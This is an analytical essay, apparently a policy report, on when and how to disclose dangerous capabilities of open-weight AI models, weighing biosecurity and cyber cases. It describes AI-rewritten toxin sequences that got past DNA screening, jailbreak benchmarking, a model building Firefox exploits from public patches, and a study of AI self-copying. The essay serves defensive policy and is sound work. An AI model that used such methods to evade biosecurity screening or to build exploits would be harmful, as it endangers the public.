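Mistakes in biology are also harder to undo. A company can restore its files after a cyberattack, but an engineered virus could spread faster than governments could contain it. Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), noted on a Microsoft Research podcast that only a few countries suppressed Covid-19 and that something like the 1918 influenza could kill far more people. If one successful attack could do that much harm, even a small increase in its probability could outweigh the benefits of many useful publications.

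Alexanian also noted that defenders have an advantage in biology because a design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the protein or virus. Most people who want to do that have to order DNA, which gives suppliers a chance to stop them.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper. It means the risk that true information will spread and cause harm or help someone cause it. False alarms can also do damage, but the term doesn't cover them.

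Three of the kinds of information hazard Bostrom listed apply to capability warnings. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, create a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard even without the details, as the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb once was. An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already available. An attacker may know of hundreds of possible methods but not which one is worth the effort, and a worried expert can unintentionally reveal it.

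A warning about an open-weight model can create data, idea and attention hazards. It can reveal the prompts or training method that bring out the capability, suggest that a certain kind of model could help someone get around a particular safeguard, and draw attention to one model among the many thousands that anyone can download.

Vetting works best against data hazards, because a committee can hold the prompts and decide who gets them. It does much less against idea and attention hazards, because nobody can limit a headline to approved readers. Bostrom's categories don't measure how large these risks are, so the finder still has to weigh them against the harm of leaving defenders uninformed.

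### The Paraphrase Project

The Paraphrase Project is probably the closest precedent for a warning about released AI models, because it began with protein-design tools that anyone could download. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete case for an October workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether open-source tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its structure but its amino-acid sequence no longer resembled the original. Wittmann generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin.

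Companies that make DNA check who their customers are and use screening software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz and Wittmann took the rewritten versions to the leaders of Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies. The software at both companies let the rewritten versions through.

Horvitz's group then had to decide who else should know. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, read the paper at the workshop and told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute it. Jake Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, suggested including anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment in a few hours, since they were already close to the problem. "There's no point in trying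 to erect a door behind them", he said, but he saw no reason to open the door to everyone else.

The group copied the emergency response teams that handle software flaws and asked Microsoft's security staff for advice. It told people in stages:

| When | Who learned of the problem | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Two DNA suppliers; a few workshop participants and White House officials | The rewritten ricin sequences for the suppliers to test; a short paper for the others |
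| The next ten months or so | Screening-software makers, DNA suppliers and biosecurity bodies working on a fix | Larger test sets, results and software changes |
| July 2024 | The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group | The vulnerability, the fix and where to get updated software |
| December 2024 | The public | A preliminary paper without many of the details |
| October 2025 | The public, and researchers who pass vetting | A paper in *Science*; the sensitive data and code on application |

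Wittmann said on the podcast that all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. The group spent much longer testing whether the fix worked for anything other than ricin. Diggans and colleagues chose 72 proteins (62 toxins and ten viral proteins) and generated more than 75,000 variants of them.

According to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, one screening tool caught only about 23% of the variants before the upgrades, and the tools caught 72% on average afterwards. The Tech reports that the updated software caught almost all of the potentially hazardous sequences. Both accounts can be right, because many of the variants probably would not have worked as toxins, and the researchers cared most about those that computer predictions rated likely to work. A small fraction of the variants still got through.

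Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that laboratory tests would be an important check but that treaties against biological weapons might rule them out. Some of the same researchers later ran an experiment with harmless proteins, which suggested that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the updated software without stopping the protein from working.

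Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tried a harder form of evasion against four updated screening tools. Two still worked without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. They concluded that the updated software is effective against widely used design tools. They warned that the software would stop working if better tools could design functional proteins that barely resemble natural ones, and replacements that predict what a sequence does aren't ready for use.

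Nobody could recall the design tools, so the group improved the screening instead. The finding stayed private for months, although anyone with the same free tools could have had the same idea. This problem may also have been easier to fix than a dangerous capability in an open-weight language model, because a few dozen companies could do most of the work by updating their software. If a model could coach someone through many stages of making a weapon, a single update at the DNA suppliers would not be enough.

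### Giving the data to vetted researchers

The fix took weeks, but Wittmann said the group then spent one and a half to two years working out what to publish and how. Some experts it consulted wanted full disclosure so that people could build defences, while others thought nobody should ever share such information. Alexanian concluded that biology has even less consensus on this than computer security does.

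The group first sent *Science* a paper that left out sensitive details. The journal rejected it because the description was too vague to reproduce the work. Reproducibility is a normal and reasonable requirement for a scientific journal. Horvitz then proposed that IBBIS hold the details and decide who could see them.

IBBIS sorts the restricted material into three tiers. The least sensitive tier contains the rewritten protein sequences. The next adds whether the screening software caught each one, which would show an attacker which versions to try. The most sensitive tier contains the code that generates the sequences, because it would save an attacker from having to assemble the tools.

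Researchers who want access state who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Alexanian expects most people with a recognisable institution or a good explanation to get access. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the rules allow IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed and to hand it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment so that the system doesn't depend on annual grants.

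This arrangement allowed the group to publish more than it had before. Alexanian said the group put much of the information missing from the 2024 version back into the final paper, because it had asked whether publishing each item would really make an attacker's work easier. Protein designers told her they found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data. A finder who keeps everything secret may fail to persuade even people who want to help.

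Other organisations are vetting people who want to use AI tools for biology. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends access controls that match each tool's level of risk. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a version of this for organisations that explain who they are and what they want to do. Once a model's weights are public, a finder can restrict access only to the method of getting a dangerous result out of it.

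### The altered bird flu papers

*Science* had faced a similar problem in 2011, when no organisation like IBBIS was ready to hold the details. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

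In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board accepted that some scientists and health officials would need the full version, and the government began looking for a way to give it to them.

Nobody found a way in time to share the details only with vetted people. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, made up largely of flu researchers, concluded that setting up such a system quickly wasn't practical. It was unclear who would hold the details and who would decide which country's scientists could read them. The participants favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, arguing that health workers watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses needed to know what to look for.

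In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised papers made clearer that the altered viruses were less deadly than many people had assumed, since ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. The majority thought the details would not immediately enable misuse and could help with monitoring outbreaks. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

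Removing details is of little use without a way to deliver them to the people who need them, and the board recommended removing them before anyone had arranged one. The Microsoft group's recipients were also much easier to reach, because only a few dozen companies needed a software update, while the flu findings mattered to health agencies wherever the virus circulated.

Timing also mattered. When the board made its recommendation, Fouchier had already described his results at a conference and both papers were with the journals. Horvitz's group began limiting who knew within weeks of its discovery. Anyone who gets a dangerous result from an open-weight model should likewise limit who knows before submitting a paper or giving a talk.

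### What to publish about a model's ability

Test results raise a similar problem, because an attacker can learn from a high score that a model is worth asking for help. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), the former US defence official Rebecca Hersman repeats the best-known result, that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts, and adds that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. It is unclear from her account whether AI developers or governments heard the result before the public did.

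MLCommons, an industry and academic group that develops AI tests, has published the reasoning it uses to decide what to release. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight open-weight models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. They treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow, rather than the harm they expected in a typical case.

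For each type of hazard, they considered how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether anyone could reverse it. They also asked whether the content has any lawful use, how sophisticated the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack information or materials. That last question is especially useful for a capability warning, because a group with no laboratory gains little from better instructions, while a well-equipped group stuck on one step might gain a great deal.

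For weapons that kill indiscriminately, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. They do plan to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation later. The material has no lawful purpose, but child-safety experts told them that these results would help organisations that respond to this abuse. They will publish them only with margins of error, because a sensitive claim about a named model should be accurate. Their automated grading isn't yet reliable enough for that, so for now they withhold each model's results on every type of hazard. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the evidence under controlled conditions.

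These criteria suit a public ranking better than a warning. A pooled score for weapons might show that open-weight models as a group are easy to misuse, but a health agency would not learn which model had the problem. The rule also spares individual developers embarrassment, and some of the researchers work for companies that release open-weight models, including Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft. It would be better to leave the model's name out of the public warning and give it to the agencies that have to respond.

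### Mistakes, exclusion and delay

The people who decide who gets access can make mistakes. The flu board changed its mind within about three months, and the Microsoft group received contradictory advice from serious experts. A committee can also let in the wrong person. The FBI concluded that the scientist who posted anthrax spores to US politicians and journalists in 2001 worked at an army biodefence laboratory, although he died before any trial and some scientists have questioned the evidence. A committee that checked his employer would have considered him well suited for access.

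Restriction also leaves some countries exposed. The gene synthesis consortium has more than 40 members in ten countries. A DNA supplier outside it could have kept using vulnerable software after July 2024 without hearing about the fix. Hersman wants a US centre where government and AI companies can share classified information about biological and other threats, but she expects the cleared group to stay small and limited to US citizens. She also notes that silence can be a company's safest choice, because sharing a finding might be a crime under laws against spreading weapons information. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he could publish his flu paper. If the most capable open-weight models come from China, rules like these could stop a US finder from explaining a problem to the developer or to Chinese health officials.

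Revealing which companies are protected can sometimes help attackers. The US think tank IFP estimates that screening DNA orders can substantially reduce the risk if roughly 80% of commercial suppliers do it and attackers can't tell which ones don't. A public list of the suppliers still using old software would help customers choose a safer company, but it would also show an attacker where to order.

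Vetting can also be slow. Biohub, a research organisation that offers AI models for biology, says in its *Request for Research Access* that reviews may take up to 30 days. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, raises the same worry about delays from restricting biological data. Scientists began designing Covid-19 vaccines within days of Chinese researchers publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and a month's wait for access would have seriously delayed that work.

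Committees could avoid much of the delay by approving people before an emergency. Hersman proposes a core group of cleared experts, one-off briefings for others as needed, and less sensitive versions of each report for wider use. A vaccine agency could then learn on the first day which kind of threat to prepare for, and ask for the details later if necessary.

Even a fast and careful committee controls only its own copy of the details. If another team finds equally good prompts for the same open-weight model, secrecy no longer protects defenders, so the committee should release more to them.

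## The case that most warnings are unnecessary

Warning software makers, a government office, the public or a vetted committee is worthwhile only if the model makes some harm more likely. Sceptics think most open-weight models don't, or not by enough to justify a warning. Several of them want more testing of open models but object to treating a high test score as an emergency.

### What does the model add?

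People who think most warnings are unnecessary mainly look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step procedure for assessing it. The analyst first identifies the attackers and how they would use the model, then describes the harm that occurs without open models and the existing defences. Next, the analyst assesses how much risk the model adds, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

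How much danger an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a virus adds little to a web search. An open model lacks the safeguards that a closed model's provider maintains, but those sometimes fail, and a provider can't always tell a criminal looking for software flaws from a maintainer doing the same thing.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps out. They called those six insufficient to show that open models had made things worse, but did not call them wrong. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because hackers already had free tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with an open one. They judged the marginal risk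 considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models could imitate a particular person, ran on an ordinary laptop and had already been used to hurt people. Several of the researchers worked for organisations with an interest in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the second result shows that the procedure can count against open models.

The low cyber estimate assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The second assumption looks doubtful now that Anthropic's researchers have got GLM-5.3 Flash to build a Chrome attack for about $20. Criminals were already exploiting published flaws that had patches, so the model mainly makes attacks faster and cheaper. That is a small change for an organisation that installs updates within a day, but a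 serious one for a hospital that takes a month, so the hospital should get a warning even by the sceptics' own test.

Sceptics can also make the marginal risk look small by choosing a recent baseline, which hides the gradual build-up of risk that OpenAI's researchers warned about in their gpt-oss study. Comparing each model with what attackers could do at a fixed date would avoid this. Tse and colleagues say that a capability is more likely to lead to unchecked misuse in an open model than in a closed one, so they would set a lower threshold of concern for open weights. They accept, though, that the risk from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

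### Lambert's argument about Mythos

OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 post in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes the alarm about open models that accompanied GPT-2, and again GPT-4 in 2023, and says both waves "came and went". Those two false alarms are only weak evidence that a new warning is also false, because models have become far more capable, and the post concedes that the danger to computer networks is more tangible than the earlier fears.

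In the April post, Lambert also predicted that cost would limit misuse. Lambert guessed that a model the size of Claude Mythos Preview might need around 100 high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day, and expected open models to take 6 to 18 months to match closed ones. GLM-5.3 undercut both estimates, coming close to Mythos Preview on complete ExploitBench attacks with roughly a tenth of the parameters Lambert had guessed for that model. Its weights were public less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

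In early October, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 supported his view. An open model had reached the ability that people feared, and its weights had been out for over a month, but he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He would have expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new kind of danger. He wrote that predictions of unprecedented harm from current open models were falsifiable and that events seemed to be proving them wrong.

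Then a wave of critical software vulnerabilities came to light, on what Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, called probably the worst day in cybersecurity history. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that he was not a cyber expert. He regretted not defining "fine". He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and he gave more credit to those in AI safety who had calmly predicted a period of instability. But he had seen only technology companies working much harder, which he distinguished from public infrastructure going down. He also pointed out that a flaw is one step in an attack. A hacker with a Firefox exploit, for example, still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

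Lambert was right to ask alarmed people for predictions that could be proved wrong, but a quiet month is a poor test of those predictions. If open models caused one disaster a year on average, the chance of seeing none in any given five weeks would still be about 90%. September also differed from April because Anthropic's partners had spent the months in between using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. When criminals run a model on their own computers, no provider has a record of it, so there would be little public evidence even if misuse were common.

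Lambert's revised position is also compatible with sending warnings. He was answering people who had predicted "an actual disaster", as the podcaster Rob Wiblin put it in April. A notice telling network operators that attacks have become cheaper, and that they should install updates within two days, describes the turbulence Lambert now expects rather than a disaster.

### The Hong trial: AI help at the laboratory bench

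The sceptics' best experimental evidence comes from biology, where AI models had begun to outscore specialists on written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

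Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

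The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group finished that task about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

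So few people finished the core sequence that the main comparison could show little. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They therefore pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may even have made success less likely. The result is evidence against an enormous benefit from those models, but it doesn't rule out one that a health agency would want to know about.

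The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by registering the main measure in advance and analysing the data without knowing who had used AI.

### Why a high score may not help a beginner

The models available to participants included o3, which had beaten most expert virologists on SecureBio's test. Experts write the questions in such tests, in technical language. Someone with their training can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, but a beginner may not notice the error.

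In the DNA task, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because people learn manual skills more easily by watching someone. Using the models more did not make participants more likely to succeed at the cell-growing task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

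Anyone who judged the danger from novices by o3's test score would probably have overestimated it. A biology warning should therefore make clear whether its evidence comes from written questions or from people working in a laboratory.

The trial is much weaker evidence about a warning issued in late 2026. GPT-5 became available to participants only in August, towards the end, and stronger models have followed. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since later tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. Participants also could not retrain the models, as someone with a copy of open weights can. The trial did not include trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show whether AI helps with those.

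### What too many warnings cost

People who hear too many false alarms respond more slowly to every alarm. This alarm fatigue is a particular danger for open-source maintainers, who already spend hours on mistaken reports of flaws. It would help to send fewer warnings and to state in each one who needs to act and what they should do.

Vague warnings also damage the reputation of whoever sends them. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports a dispute about an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a network of hijacked computers capable of taking over the whole internet. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the attack would work, how the network would survive or how it would escape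 the police. Amodei was describing agents that act on their own, but people who find a dangerous capability in released weights could use Martin's objections as a checklist for their own warnings.

Partial findings are also easy to exaggerate. On 12 October, Anthropic published a study of whether AI could copy itself from device to device. Centrum.cz's *Otevřené modely AI nikdo nevypne, varuje Anthropic* (2026) reported in its headline that small models could manage some of the steps, but explained further down that no model in the study had reliably spread by itself.

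Careful forecasters can lose credibility unfairly. In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares people who give a probability of rapid AI progress with Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were almost certain he would lose. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster should lose some credibility but not all of it. The same applies to capability warnings if the finder gives a rough probability and a date. Otherwise, critics can call any quiet period a failure, and the finder can always say the danger is still coming.

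Supporters of open models also worry that governments will respond to warnings with bans. Lambert argued in April that a country that banned open models would lose influence over them while other countries kept building them. An unnamed source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months, according to Lawfare. One anonymous source is thin evidence, but governments do sometimes react drastically to a private warning. In June 2026, Amazon told the White House about a way around the safeguards on Fable, a closed Anthropic model. The government then imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos so broad that Anthropic withdrew both, as Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts.

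Rivals gain when a warning leads to restrictions on an open model. *when guardrails go wrong*, an opinion piece in favour of open models, accuses closed-model companies of lobbying harder as open competitors catch up. A commercial motive doesn't make a competitor's warning false, but a government institute or university should repeat the test before anyone proposes a restriction.

Some critics of AI alarm want more preparation. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an October 2026 essay, suggests that warnings of human extinction may be sincere but wrong, and may set back AI safety. It also describes serious underinvestment in protection against pandemics and large cyberattacks. It recommends strengthening defences that would be useful whether or not AI made an attack more likely, and many steps in a sensible capability warning would also be useful either way.

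### Why a disaster might not have happened yet

People who favour warnings reply that a quiet period could mean the model adds little, that defenders fixed the important flaws in time, or that attackers are still learning to use it. Lambert took reports of overstretched cyber emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. If he is right, those teams needed to know what was coming, and their success is a poor reason to stop warning them.

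There is some evidence for delay. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, takes the opposite view from Lambert. His *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites findings by CrowdStrike and Google that attackers already use AI to write malicious software. He expects open weights to let them look for unknown flaws without being observed. Attackers could keep such flaws for months before using them.

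Investigators could tell these explanations apart by looking for different patterns:

| Explanation for the quiet | What investigators would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The model adds little | Attacks follow their earlier trend, even against organisations that install updates slowly |
| Defenders acted in time | Attackers try the new methods and mostly fail; the damage falls on organisations that heard late or had not installed updates |
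| Attackers need more time | Later investigations uncover break-ins that began soon after the release; police find modified copies of the model on seized computers |

Comparing organisations that install updates quickly with similar ones that don't would be particularly useful. If both groups stayed safe for a year, the sceptics would have a strong case. Both sides could agree on the measure and the date before the next major release, so that neither could change them afterwards.

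Real-world records will be much less informative in biology, because attacks are so rare that even ten years without one would be consistent with a worrying level of risk. It would be better to repeat the Hong trial with a current open-weight model and include people with some biological training. The new trial would need many more participants or a longer period, since only nine of the original 153 completed the core tasks.

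## Does a warning help attackers?

A warning can waste defenders' time, and it can also tell attackers something they didn't know. The harm from informing attackers depends on how many of them learn from the warning and how many defenders act on it. The best evidence comes from published software flaws, because people have been publishing them for decades and have recorded many of the attacks that followed.

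### Attacks before and after disclosure

In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, then at the security company Symantec, searched records from customers' computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws. They found that some of the files had appeared before the flaws became public, so secrecy had not protected those customers. Attacks became far more common after disclosure, which suggests that publication brought in criminals who hadn't known about the flaws.

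The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of publishing. Attackers who know a secret flaw tend to use it sparingly, and security companies miss many of those attacks, so the count before disclosure is too low. Companies often publish a flaw because they have noticed attacks, which may already have been growing. Most announcements also come with a patch, which attackers can study to locate the flaw. The rise in attacks therefore doesn't show how many attackers learned from the announcement alone.

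Counts of published flaws are even harder to interpret. Mozilla used to group many of the Firefox memory errors it found itself under one CVE number and now publishes a separate advisory for each, so the count can rise steeply without Firefox becoming less safe. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, call CVE counts an unreliable measure of security, partly because vendors don't have to number flaws they find themselves.

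*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises several economic models of how vendors, attackers and users behave. In the best-known, by Arora and colleagues, a coordinator chooses how long to keep a flaw secret and the vendor chooses when to patch it. The best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry. Choi and colleagues took into account that a patch protects only people who install it, while disclosure helps attackers find the flaw in everyone else's copy. Rescorla looked at statistics and found no clear evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software much better.

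Canann's model, which adds profit-seeking attackers and users who differ from one another, is the most useful for capability warnings. In it, disclosure helps only if attackers can find flaws so cheaply that they would attack anyway, and if enough users still install the patch. A finder who warns the public about an open-weight model is likewise betting that attackers would soon have noticed the capability and that defenders will respond.

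Landolt and colleagues say that private disclosure works under three conditions: attackers don't yet know about the flaw, the vendor can patch it before someone else finds it, and attackers need longer to work backwards from the patch than users need to install it. They argue that AI is weakening all three, and cite research suggesting that working backwards from a patch now takes hours instead of days or weeks. Such figures need care, since averages of the time from publication to attack usually leave out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits. A capability warning contains no patch to work backwards from, so the third condition matters mainly for the fixes that defenders publish afterwards.

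### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so anyone can see a security fix before the version containing it reaches users. Security specialists call the time in between the patch gap. In autumn 2026 Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave the model only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they gave the model a few simple tools and told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the released browser, and it then worked without help. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor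 clicking on anything.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. Attacking each version cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total. Some of that paid for a realistic offline test environment, which a criminal might not need. But the $1,000 leaves out the cost of learning how to run the attack.

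Against the most recent versions, the published fixes were not enough. The model also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which KIberblick reports it found again in every attempt. Epoch told Mozilla about the flaw and kept it private until Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Two days later, Epoch published its full report, disclosing the capability, which no Firefox update could remove.

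Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. They point to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had reported promising cyber results and planned to release the weights in early November. No company hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers described it as a security exercise but otherwise behaved much as attackers would.

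### Publishing a fix and announcing a capability

The experiment is strong evidence that attackers can use a published fix before users receive it. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla's developers have used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to find flaws since February, and have released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Mozilla saw signs that GLM-5.3 could exploit some of the fixes for flaws that stronger models had found. Defenders with access to the best closed models may therefore be revealing flaws to attackers who have only open ones.

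Mozilla now releases updates weekly and keeps some tests private until the fix ships, because a test that checks for an old flaw can reveal how to trigger it. It also plans to stagger fixes to different layers of the browser's protection, so that an attacker who works out one flaw gets less help with the next. Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, dates Mozilla's explanation of this plan to 29 October, the day of Epoch's report. These measures would make sense even if nobody had published a test of GLM-5.3.

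The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether announcing what a model can do helps attackers. A fix shows readers which part of the program was wrong, whereas a capability warning tells them that a model may be good at finding such flaws. Epoch did not compare attackers who had heard a warning with attackers who hadn't, and couldn't easily have done so, because every version it tested came out after Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3's cyber ability in August. Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

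Building an attack is also only one step in using it, as Lambert pointed out. But Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* notes that this used to be the step that most needed scarce expertise, and that the best models have largely removed that obstacle. A warning that an open model can build attacks too would be most useful to criminals who already know how to do the other steps.

Epoch's report is a public capability warning. A criminal who had never thought of pointing GLM-5.3 at unreleased fixes could get the idea from it. But browser makers had to know the method works before they would change how they publish fixes, and many projects besides Firefox face the same problem.

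### Did anyone use the model more after a warning?

None of these studies measures how many people downloaded or misused a model after a warning. GLM-5.3 was downloaded more than 410,000 times in a month, but that count doesn't show whether a warning helped attackers. It includes maintainers checking their own code as well as criminals, and it may leave out people who rent the model from a hosting company. It also can't be compared with downloads before a warning, because Z.ai announced the model's cyber ability before releasing the weights.

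GLM-5.2 would be a better test. Z.ai released it without any cyber results, the press reported on its hacking ability nine days later, and CAISI published its assessment a month after the release. Hugging Face could compare daily downloads around those dates with downloads of a similar model that got no such attention. Hosting companies could also report how many suspicious cyber requests they saw, though this would miss privately run copies.

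October's wave of critical flaws, which Lambert says earned the name "Black October", came within a month of Anthropic's public warning about GLM-5.3. But these were mostly flaws that people disclosed, and disclosures also rise when maintainers search harder. Lambert's best guess was that work to repair the internet had sped up. The timing fits that explanation as well as it fits the idea that warnings encouraged attackers.

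### A simple rule

Without direct measurements, a finder has to estimate. A simple rule compares how much a warning helps each side:

A warning is worth issuing if it reduces the number of unprotected targets by a larger factor than it increases the number of attackers who know about the capability. For example, a warning that doubles the number of attackers who know is worth issuing if it cuts the number of unprotected targets by more than half.

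The multiplication comes from the model that Landolt and colleagues use, in which each successful attack does its full damage multiplied by the share of computers that still lack the patch. If a warning doubles the number of attackers but halves the share of unprotected targets, expected harm stays the same. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates from data.

| Illustrative case | Attackers who know | Protected targets | Calculation | Decision |
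|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, public warning | 40% to 60% | 20% to 60% | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | Publish |
| Biology, public warning | 5% to 20% | 10% to 30% | 4 × 0.78 = 3.1 | Don't publish |
| Biology, private notice | 5% to 6% | 10% to 30% | 1.2 × 0.78 = 0.93 | Tell defenders privately |

In the cyber case, the warning halves the unprotected share, from 80% to 40%. Many attackers already know about the capability, so the warning can't increase their number much. In the biology case, a public warning quadruples the number of attackers who know, while the unprotected share falls only from 90% to 70%. A private notice to DNA suppliers and health agencies gives the same protection with far less publicity.

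The cyber decision would hold even if the estimates were far off. If the share of attackers who knew rose to 75%, the product would still be only 0.94. For the private biology notice, small errors could reverse the result. If a leak brought the share of informed attackers to 7% instead of 6%, the product would be about 1.09 and the notice would do more harm than good. It would also do more harm than good if recipients protected only 20% of targets instead of 30%. A finder with a result this close to 1 should tell fewer people at first and choose those who can do the most.

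### What the rule leaves out

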